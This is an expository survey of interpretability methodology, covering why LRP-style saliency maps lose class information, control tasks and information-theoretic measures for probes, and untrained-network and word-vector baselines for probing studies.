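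### Chains of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found a different reason why LRP and related methods can lose track of the class. A common form of LRP, the z⁺ rule, divides the relevance rⱼ of each unit among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [(wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ(wₖⱼhₖ)⁺] rⱼ

Here hᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j, and the superscript ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use this rule. For each layer, the fractions in the brackets form a matrix Z with no negative entries. The map is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙr, where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels and r selects the class.

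Suppose every layer has the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], ignoring the scaling of the fractions, and the two classes start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their maps are then the two columns of the product of the layer matrices.

| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The starting vectors are ½(1, 1) plus or minus ½(1, −1). Each multiplication by A triples the part they share and leaves the part that differs unchanged, so after n layers the differing part is 1/3ⁿ the size of the shared part. After 16 layers, one map is (21,523,361, 21,523,360) and the other has the same entries in reverse order. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds both entries to the same number, which makes the two maps identical.

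The product can approach rank one even when the matrices differ. Multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces the product's columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span, and the cone narrows with each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit, no column of this limit is zero, and no two of its columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, so multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), a multiple of c. The choice of class then affects only the size and possibly the sign of the map, and software usually removes differences in size by rescaling the map before showing it.

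Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] rotates every vector by 45° and stretches it, so the columns of its powers stay at right angles. But powers of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] collapse as fast as those of A, to maps that differ only in sign.

### Which methods converge

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the collapse goes in them. They replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. They used 200 images for each of three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images.

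| Method | Backward rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | Positive and negative contributions; equals gradient times input in ReLU networks | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Compares activations with those for a reference input; positive and negative parts affect each other | Does not converge |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP-α1β0 | Positive contributions only | Converge |
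| LRP-α2β1 | Positive contributions count double | Converges |
| LRP-α5β4 | Positive weighted 5, negative 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Replace or rescale the weights with patterns estimated from data | Converge |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Discard negative or small values on the way back | Converge |

The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method that converged, except LRP-α5β4 on VGG-16. For LRP-α1β0, it was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. DeepLIFT also converged when Sixt and colleagues removed its exchange between positive and negative parts.

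The maps confirmed these results. For converging methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. The LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were indistinguishable by eye.

The theorem applies to the z⁺ rule but not to every method in the table. For PatternAttribution, the evidence is empirical and comes from a single set of patterns. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU in the backward pass, so its calculation is not a product of fixed matrices. Convolutions slow the collapse. A 1×1 filter connects each location only to itself, so columns for different locations are orthogonal, a case the theorem excludes. The maps then converge within each location, but the balance between locations can still depend on the class. Larger filters overlap and gradually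 spread the convergence across the image.

Zheng and colleagues object that the theory predicts no effect from any change to the top layers, yet deleting most of the weights there changed the maps considerably. But the deletion left only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. This could confine the relevance to a few locations, and convolutions would preserve that pattern, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem.

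They also tested Binder and colleagues' idea that maps survive randomization because strong activations stay important. Starting from only the weakest tenth of a high layer's nonzero activations gave nearly the same map as starting from the strongest tenth, so strong activations cannot be the whole explanation.

### Tests on images with a known answer

The best evidence for these methods comes from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They generated 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and asked a network questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. Since the answer depends on one object, a good map should put most of its score on that object. The numbers below are shares of the total score, averaged over correctly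 answered questions.

| Method | On the target object | On any object | On the target, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

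Here, about four fifths of the score that guided backpropagation gives to objects falls on the right one. An edge detector could not do this, because it would mark every object regardless of the question. LRP does better still, and its best version uses the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer, the same rule to which the theorem applies.

Arras and colleagues suggest that the collapse may matter mainly in very deep networks, since theirs has 12 layers, but Sixt and colleagues measured it in a network with six. The two groups' results more likely differ because they varied different things. The theorem concerns a fixed input and a change of class. In the question-answering network, the question enters after the convolutional layers and changes the activations above them, which changes the matrices Z. The map can therefore change with the question even if it doesn't depend on r. Arras and colleagues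 always explained the answer the network gave, so they didn't test whether "metal" and "rubber" would get different maps for the same question.

The ranking also depends on which variant of each method is used. Arras and colleagues reported the variant that scored best against the known objects, but a user without the right answers could not choose it that way. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black image. On large targets, the plain gradient beat guided backpropagation.

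They also argue that an image classifier detects the same features whatever the class and combines them only in its last layer, so it isn't surprising that maps for different classes look similar. That is reasonable for a photograph of one object. But if a picture contains both a cat and a dog, the last layer determines which animal raises which score, and a map that doesn't depend on that layer cannot show this.

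Supporters of LRP have also defended it on the basis of Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory that approximates each layer by a linear function around a chosen reference point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that the method reduces to a form of gradient times input if small changes in a layer's input leave its reference point unchanged, and that otherwise the points can be chosen to justify any map. The theory therefore gives no independent reason to trust the z⁺ rule.

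### Variants that keep class information

Some versions of LRP are designed to restore the influence of the class. Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each to sum to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. In the three-layer example above, this gives (14, 13)/27 − (13, 14)/27 = (1, −1)/27, which is the part that distinguishes the classes. The difference still shrinks with depth, however, and the subtraction fails once rounding erases it. Contrastive Excitation Backprop instead introduces negative weights into the last fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues expect that adding fully connected layers below it would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

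Composite LRP uses the signed LRP-z rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16, its composite LRP maps changed mainly in the strength of whole regions. The fine detail within each region stayed the same, because convergence begins again when the backward pass reaches the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, composite LRP did not prevent the maps from converging across the whole image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid, which a few 3×3 filters can cover.

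## Probes trained on random labels

Unlike most saliency methods, a probe has its own training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations, and it gets 97% of the words in new sentences right. The probe could reach this accuracy in either of two ways. The model may have already sorted the words into nouns and verbs, so that the probe only had to read off the result. Or the activations may only identify each word, and the probe learned from its training data that "dog" is a noun.

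Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They propose measuring how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on labels that have nothing to do with language.

### Control tasks

A word type is a word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. In a control task, each type gets one random label, which all its tokens share. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew these labels from 45 tags in proportion to each tag's frequency in the real data. "Dog" might be labeled a preposition and "saw" a number. To do well, a probe must identify each word from its activation and memorize that word's label. Its predictions for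 words that never occurred in its training data can be no better than chance.

A second control task is for dependency edge prediction, in which a probe must find the word that a given word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules that work in sentences of any length: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

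In a control task, each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so memorizing the labels raises a probe's accuracy on new sentences too. Shuffling the labels separately for each example would leave no rule to learn, since "dog" could be a noun in one sentence and a number in the next. A large probe could memorize its training examples, but on new sentences both large and small probes would do no better than chance, so their accuracy there couldn't distinguish them.

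Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task. The target model stays the same for both probes. In the label test for saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues instead trained the target model itself on random labels.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, which involve two words, the simplest probe was bilinear. These are the accuracies in percent on ELMo's first contextual layer.

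| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

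On part-of-speech tagging, the three probes were almost equally accurate, but those with hidden layers learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar.

Cutting the probe's single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control accuracy for tagging from 92.8% to 80.6%, while the real accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. It lowered the selectivity of the tagging probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. The trade-off between selectivity and accuracy was greater for dependency edges. Settings that raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer to 6.2 also lowered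 its real accuracy by 1.8 points, possibly because a simpler probe cannot extract some of the information about syntax.

### Similar accuracy with different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two contextual layers with a baseline called Proj0, which passes ELMo's trained word vectors through a contextual network with random weights. The figures are for a linear probe on part-of-speech tagging. The control accuracy is the difference between the two figures they report.

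| Representation | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than random contextual weights (Proj0) and slightly less accurate than the first layer, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on properties that emerged in training. A probe with one hidden layer was marginally more accurate on Proj0 than on the second layer (97.1% against 97.0%), but its selectivity was 1.6 on Proj0 and 8.8 on the second layer.

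The control task accounts for 10.5 of the 10.8 points of difference in selectivity between Proj0 and the second layer. The experiment directly shows that words are harder to recognize in the second layer than in Proj0, while their parts of speech are just as easy to predict. This is consistent with ELMo representing part of speech partly separately from word identity. But a layer that only blurred the differences between nouns would also raise selectivity, without adding any information about grammar.

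### Memorization and information

Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They question why anyone should want that, since learning words is part of learning a language. They also object that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in a control task.

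Their deeper objection is that there is no difference between extracting a property and learning to predict it. If probing is meant to measure the information that a representation R carries about a property T, a probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing R, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error in bits (its cross-entropy). A better probe tightens the bound, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex.

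In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real labels and simplify the representation. One such function c replaces a word's activation in context with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in this replacement:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues estimated this gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fixed word vectors in only five of the languages, and by less than 9% of H(T). For dependency labels, it beat them in all eleven, by at most 12%. Some of the estimates for tags were negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish, although the true gain cannot be negative. They attributed this to the difficulty of training good enough probes on limited data.

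Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound if the question is how much information the activations contain. But the data-processing inequality implies that activations that preserve the sentence contain as much information as the sentence itself. With perfect probes, the gain would measure only how much context helps to determine a word's tag, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information, which is a reason to limit the probe in some way.

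Selectivity and gain may not differ much in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically that the two criteria have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy instead of accuracy, so they should favour similar probes. The experiments support this only weakly. Selectivity measured by accuracy and gain measured by cross-entropy had rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. However, the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion correlated about as weakly with each other.

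### Control accuracy on a random network

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by replacing GPT-2's trained weights with random ones. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed the same.

They used two ordinary probes, a logistic regression (a linear probe) and a multilayer perceptron. They also tried a method without a separate probe, which puts 200 vectors in front of the text and trains them until GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracies in percent.

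| Method | Trained GPT-2, real | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The labels are random, but a probe still has to recognize the words, and some representations make this easier than others. For example, the same linear probe had a control accuracy of 75.7% on ELMo's Proj0 and 65.2% on its second layer. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorizes well or that the representation makes words easy to recognize.

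The two checks also rank the methods in different orders. On the trained network, prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the perceptron and 40.8 for logistic regression. On the random network, its accuracy barely beat the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so by this test prompting learned the least on its own. Li and colleagues trust the second result and regard prompting as the better probe. However, prompting works by steering the network's own computation, and a random network may be impossible to steer. They suggest something similar.

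### Measuring the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label, the cost is

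L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Bob doesn't have the trained probe at first, so the message length must account for the probe too. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and simpler probes take fewer bits. In the online code, she first sends a small block of labels without using a probe. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The online codelength is the total number of bits in all the blocks. If the probe learns from few examples, the blocks start taking fewer bits early on.

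For example, encoding 1,000 labels of two kinds takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose a probe gives each label a probability of 0.5 until it has learned the task, and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.99. If it learns the real labels from 100 examples, the first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take about 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 113 bits. If it needs 800 examples to learn a control task, the total is about 803 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases.

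Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors, computed without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online codelength, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the real tags took little more than half as many bits as the random ones, so they were much easier for the probe to learn, even though the selectivity of −2.6 might suggest that it only memorized. The variational code gave similar results. Codelengths were stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracies on the control task depend heavily on the size of the probe.

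Codelength is the kind of measure of ease that Pimentel and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't settle which layer represents part of speech best. The real tags have the shortest code at layer 1, while the gap between real and random tags is largest at layer 2. Codelength also depends on the family of probes used.

### Controls for reasoning models

Researchers now often probe models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A probe on such a model may exploit something other than word identity, so it needs a different control. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's chain of reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise.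 They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone.

Earlier positions in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. The scores below are averages over 25 tasks. Each is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

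| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that a probe can partly tell where in the chain an activation comes from. The second shows that the positions' actual success rates help little, raising the score only slightly above 0.5. The real probe beat this second control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though on one task with Qwen it scored just 0.524, below the first control.

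Shuffling labels within positions also breaks the link between an activation and its question, so a probe that only learned to recognize easy questions would still beat the second control. Shuffling the labels among each question's activations would test for this.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler control. It trained a probe to predict which of four answers DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose, using the activations of all the tokens up to some point in its reasoning. This attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 87.98% of the time on new questions. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which is about chance. The paper concludes that the attention probe reads out information rather than working out the answer separately.

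The random labels don't support this conclusion, because a random answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Even a probe that could solve every question would score at chance after training on them. The control can still reveal mistakes in the experiment, such as test answers leaking into the training data. Comparing layers gives better evidence. The early layers of DeepSeek-R1 process the same questions, but probes there did poorly, and accuracy rose sharply at around layer 20. A probe that solved the questions by itself would probably have had some success earlier. In a second model, GPT-OSS, probes on the first few layers did have some success, so the argument is weaker there.

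*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) also shuffles class labels and reports an average accuracy of 0.332 on a three-class task. The paper infers from this that its probe doesn't simply separate arbitrary classes, but a probe of any capacity should score about a third on new examples after this kind of shuffling.

A control with labels that a probe can learn is more informative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes for an object's colour looked successful on accuracy alone in six models, with the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better in every model. In one version of Llama, the control probe scored 88.2% and the real probe 82.4%. The paper therefore rejected all six results.

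Some papers add a baseline that uses only the input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier that uses only short strings of letters from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on test questions, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. Unlike random labels, these baselines test whether a classifier could do as well as the probe without the model's activations.

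### High selectivity without learning

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. But a representation can encode a property even if the target model has learned nothing. Suppose a network receives each word as a list of features, one of which records whether the word ends in "-ly". A linear probe for adverbs can do well by using that feature, but the feature doesn't help it predict random labels, which don't depend on spelling. Passing the features through a wide random linear layer doesn't change what a linear probe can do, so selectivity stays the same even though the layer has learned nothing.

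Proj0 is a less extreme case. Its contextual weights are random, but a linear probe on it still had a selectivity of 20.6, about four fifths of the figure for ELMo's first layer. Some of that selectivity may come from training, because the word vectors that go into Proj0 are trained. But since its contextual weights are not, a selectivity of 20 points isn't evidence that the contextual layers learned parts of speech.

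Finding out what training contributed requires a test of model-dependence. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small transformers on identical sequences of brackets, some to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket and others to predict how many brackets were open. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type, using examples where neither the count of each bracket so far nor the last four symbols revealed it. In the third of four layers, the probes reached 96.1% accuracy on the first group and 54.3% on the second, compared with 50% by chance. The difference must come from training, because the inputs and architecture were the same. It did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

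Researchers can also follow a single model through training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) refitted real and control probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models, starting from the first step. Probe performance usually rose steadily. Selectivity can also rise because words become harder to recognize, as they are in ELMo's second layer, so such studies should report real and control accuracies separately.

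## Probes on untrained networks and on word vectors

Another way to find out what training contributed is to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the target model. Two studies did this in 2018, and in both the probes were surprisingly accurate.

### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, probed sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. One was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They trained copies of it for different tasks, such as translating English into French, and left one copy with random weights. They fitted probes for ten properties, using 100,000 training sentences for each. For comparison, they also probed the plain average of each sentence's word vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the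 properties.

| Property | Best constant guess | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
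| One word replaced or not | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training the encoder to translate raised the probe's score by 0.3 points on tense and lowered it by 30 points on word content. Tense is easy to predict without any encoder. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can predict it from the average of the word vectors.

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it scores close to chance on swapped words. The untrained encoder does much better because it multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step, which marks each word's position. Position alone should not help with replaced words, and Conneau and colleagues could not explain the encoder's success there, though they suspect some other effect of the architecture. An untrained convolutional encoder did far worse on several tasks. It scored 47.5%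 on the sequence of main phrases, compared with 77.6% after training on translation.

These encoders were only partly untrained, because their input was trained word vectors, as with Proj0. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomized the word vectors as well. They probed two-layer LSTMs for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. The table compares the first layer of an untrained network with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup column shows the results of giving each word its most common tag.

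| Task | Probe training data | Lookup | Untrained | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network raises part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points. The gain is 20 points when the probe is trained on 1% of the data, and the probe on the untrained network then does worse than the lookup table.

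Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was identifying neighbouring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations, a strategy that needs many labelled examples. To check, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks were better at tagging even though they kept less of the information that memorizing requires.

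The amount of data used to train a probe can reverse a conclusion. With all the data, a probe on an LSTM trained to reproduce its input predicted parts of speech with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the untrained network. With 1% of the data, the trained network's probe was more accurate, at 80.1% compared with 74.5%. Unlike a single accuracy figure, Voita and Titov's codelength would reflect this difference.

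### A network that designs molecules

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) found that training made almost no difference to any probe on SynFlowNet, which designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which combines simpler properties such as size and polarity. The researchers fitted linear probes for eleven properties to the network's activations on 32,054 molecules.

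The probes detected halogens perfectly and predicted size with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586.

A S and colleagues also tried an input-only baseline, which used counts of atoms and rings plus a standard fingerprint of the molecule's parts, but no activations from the network. It scored 0.612 on drug-likeness, slightly better than the activations. They then ran a harder test, using only molecules whose core structure was absent from the probe's training data. The baseline fell to 0.568, and the activations beat it by 0.019. A researcher could easily have concluded that SynFlowNet had learned some chemistry that carries over to unfamiliar molecules.

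The comparison with an untrained network makes that conclusion doubtful. A S and colleagues built the same architecture with random weights, ran the same molecules through it and refitted the probes. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.581, which differs from the trained network's score by 0.005, well within the ±0.016 spread between data splits. Training improved the score most for flexibility, by 0.036. The untrained network did marginally better on size and weight.

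Yet only the trained network can do the task of generating high-scoring molecules that chemists can make, so training must have changed something that these probes cannot detect. All eleven properties follow directly from the molecular graph that the network receives as input. A molecule's weight, for example, is a sum over its atoms, and a random network preserves enough of the input for a linear probe to recover such sums.

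A S and colleagues used only one random initialization, and they didn't repeat the comparison on the harder test with unfamiliar core structures, though they expect the same result there. Their method also found separate detectors for each halogen, but they applied it only to the trained network's activations, so an untrained network might yield them too.

### A network that plays Othello

In other cases, the trained network clearly differs from the untrained baseline. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which each move turns over the opponent's discs trapped between two of the player's own. The training data contained only lists of squares, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time,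 compared with 93.29% before training.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error rate across the eight layers, in percent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 1.7 |

A rough calculation explains the untrained network's score. About 47% of squares hold a disc on average. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on 0.47 × 0.5, or about 24%, of squares. The probes on the untrained network had about the same error rate. The occupied squares can be read directly from the list of moves, but the colours depend on every capture so far. Unlike the weight of a molecule, they take a long calculation to work out. The trained network had done most of that calculation, which the probe could not do alone.

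The study would have come close to missing this if it had used only linear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was labelling discs by colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let s be +1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black if s × p = 1 and white if s × p = −1. No weighted sum of s and p equals their product, so a linear probe can fail to read the colour even if it can read s and p perfectly. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

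Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline reached only 34 to 37%, less than the 61.8% they got without any network by guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game. The baseline therefore probably understates how well a probe can do on a random network, and the comparison by Li, Hopkins and colleagues is better evidence that training mattered. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

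Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board information in its activations. They changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. On positions that cannot occur in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

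A trained model can also be compared with an earlier checkpoint, instead of a network with random weights, to show what a stage of training added. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models for whether a prompt came from a test or an ordinary conversation. The probes could already separate the two before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers improved the separation, and later stages left it about the same.

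### What word vectors test

An untrained language model has no information about where Nairobi is, so comparing a trained model with it will usually show that training added something about geography. But training may have added only information about which words tend to occur together. Researchers can test this with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a sentence, researchers average the vectors of its words.

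Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures what training added. Word vectors carry information learned from text but involve no processing of the input, so a comparison with them measures what processing in context added. A trained language model whose later layers only copied its first layer would look very different from an untrained model but do no better than word vectors. The Othello network should do better than both baselines, because an average of one vector per move would lose the order of play, which determines the colours.

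In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used word vectors to test four published claims about language models, concerning places, dates, pain and emotions. The study used three common sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and the same kinds of linear probe as the original papers.

### Places and dates

The claims about places and dates come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 language models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token. R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death, depending on model size. They concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time, and they called these representations basic ingredients of a world model.

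Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible problem with this conclusion. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no feature for each country and no other information about location. A linear probe for latitude could give the France feature a weight of 47 and the Kenya feature a weight of 0, and so place everything at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they left each country out of the probe's training data in turn. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance would give 50%. For the largest model, the share rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when the place's country was left out. They regard this as weak evidence that the model represents location and not just countries.

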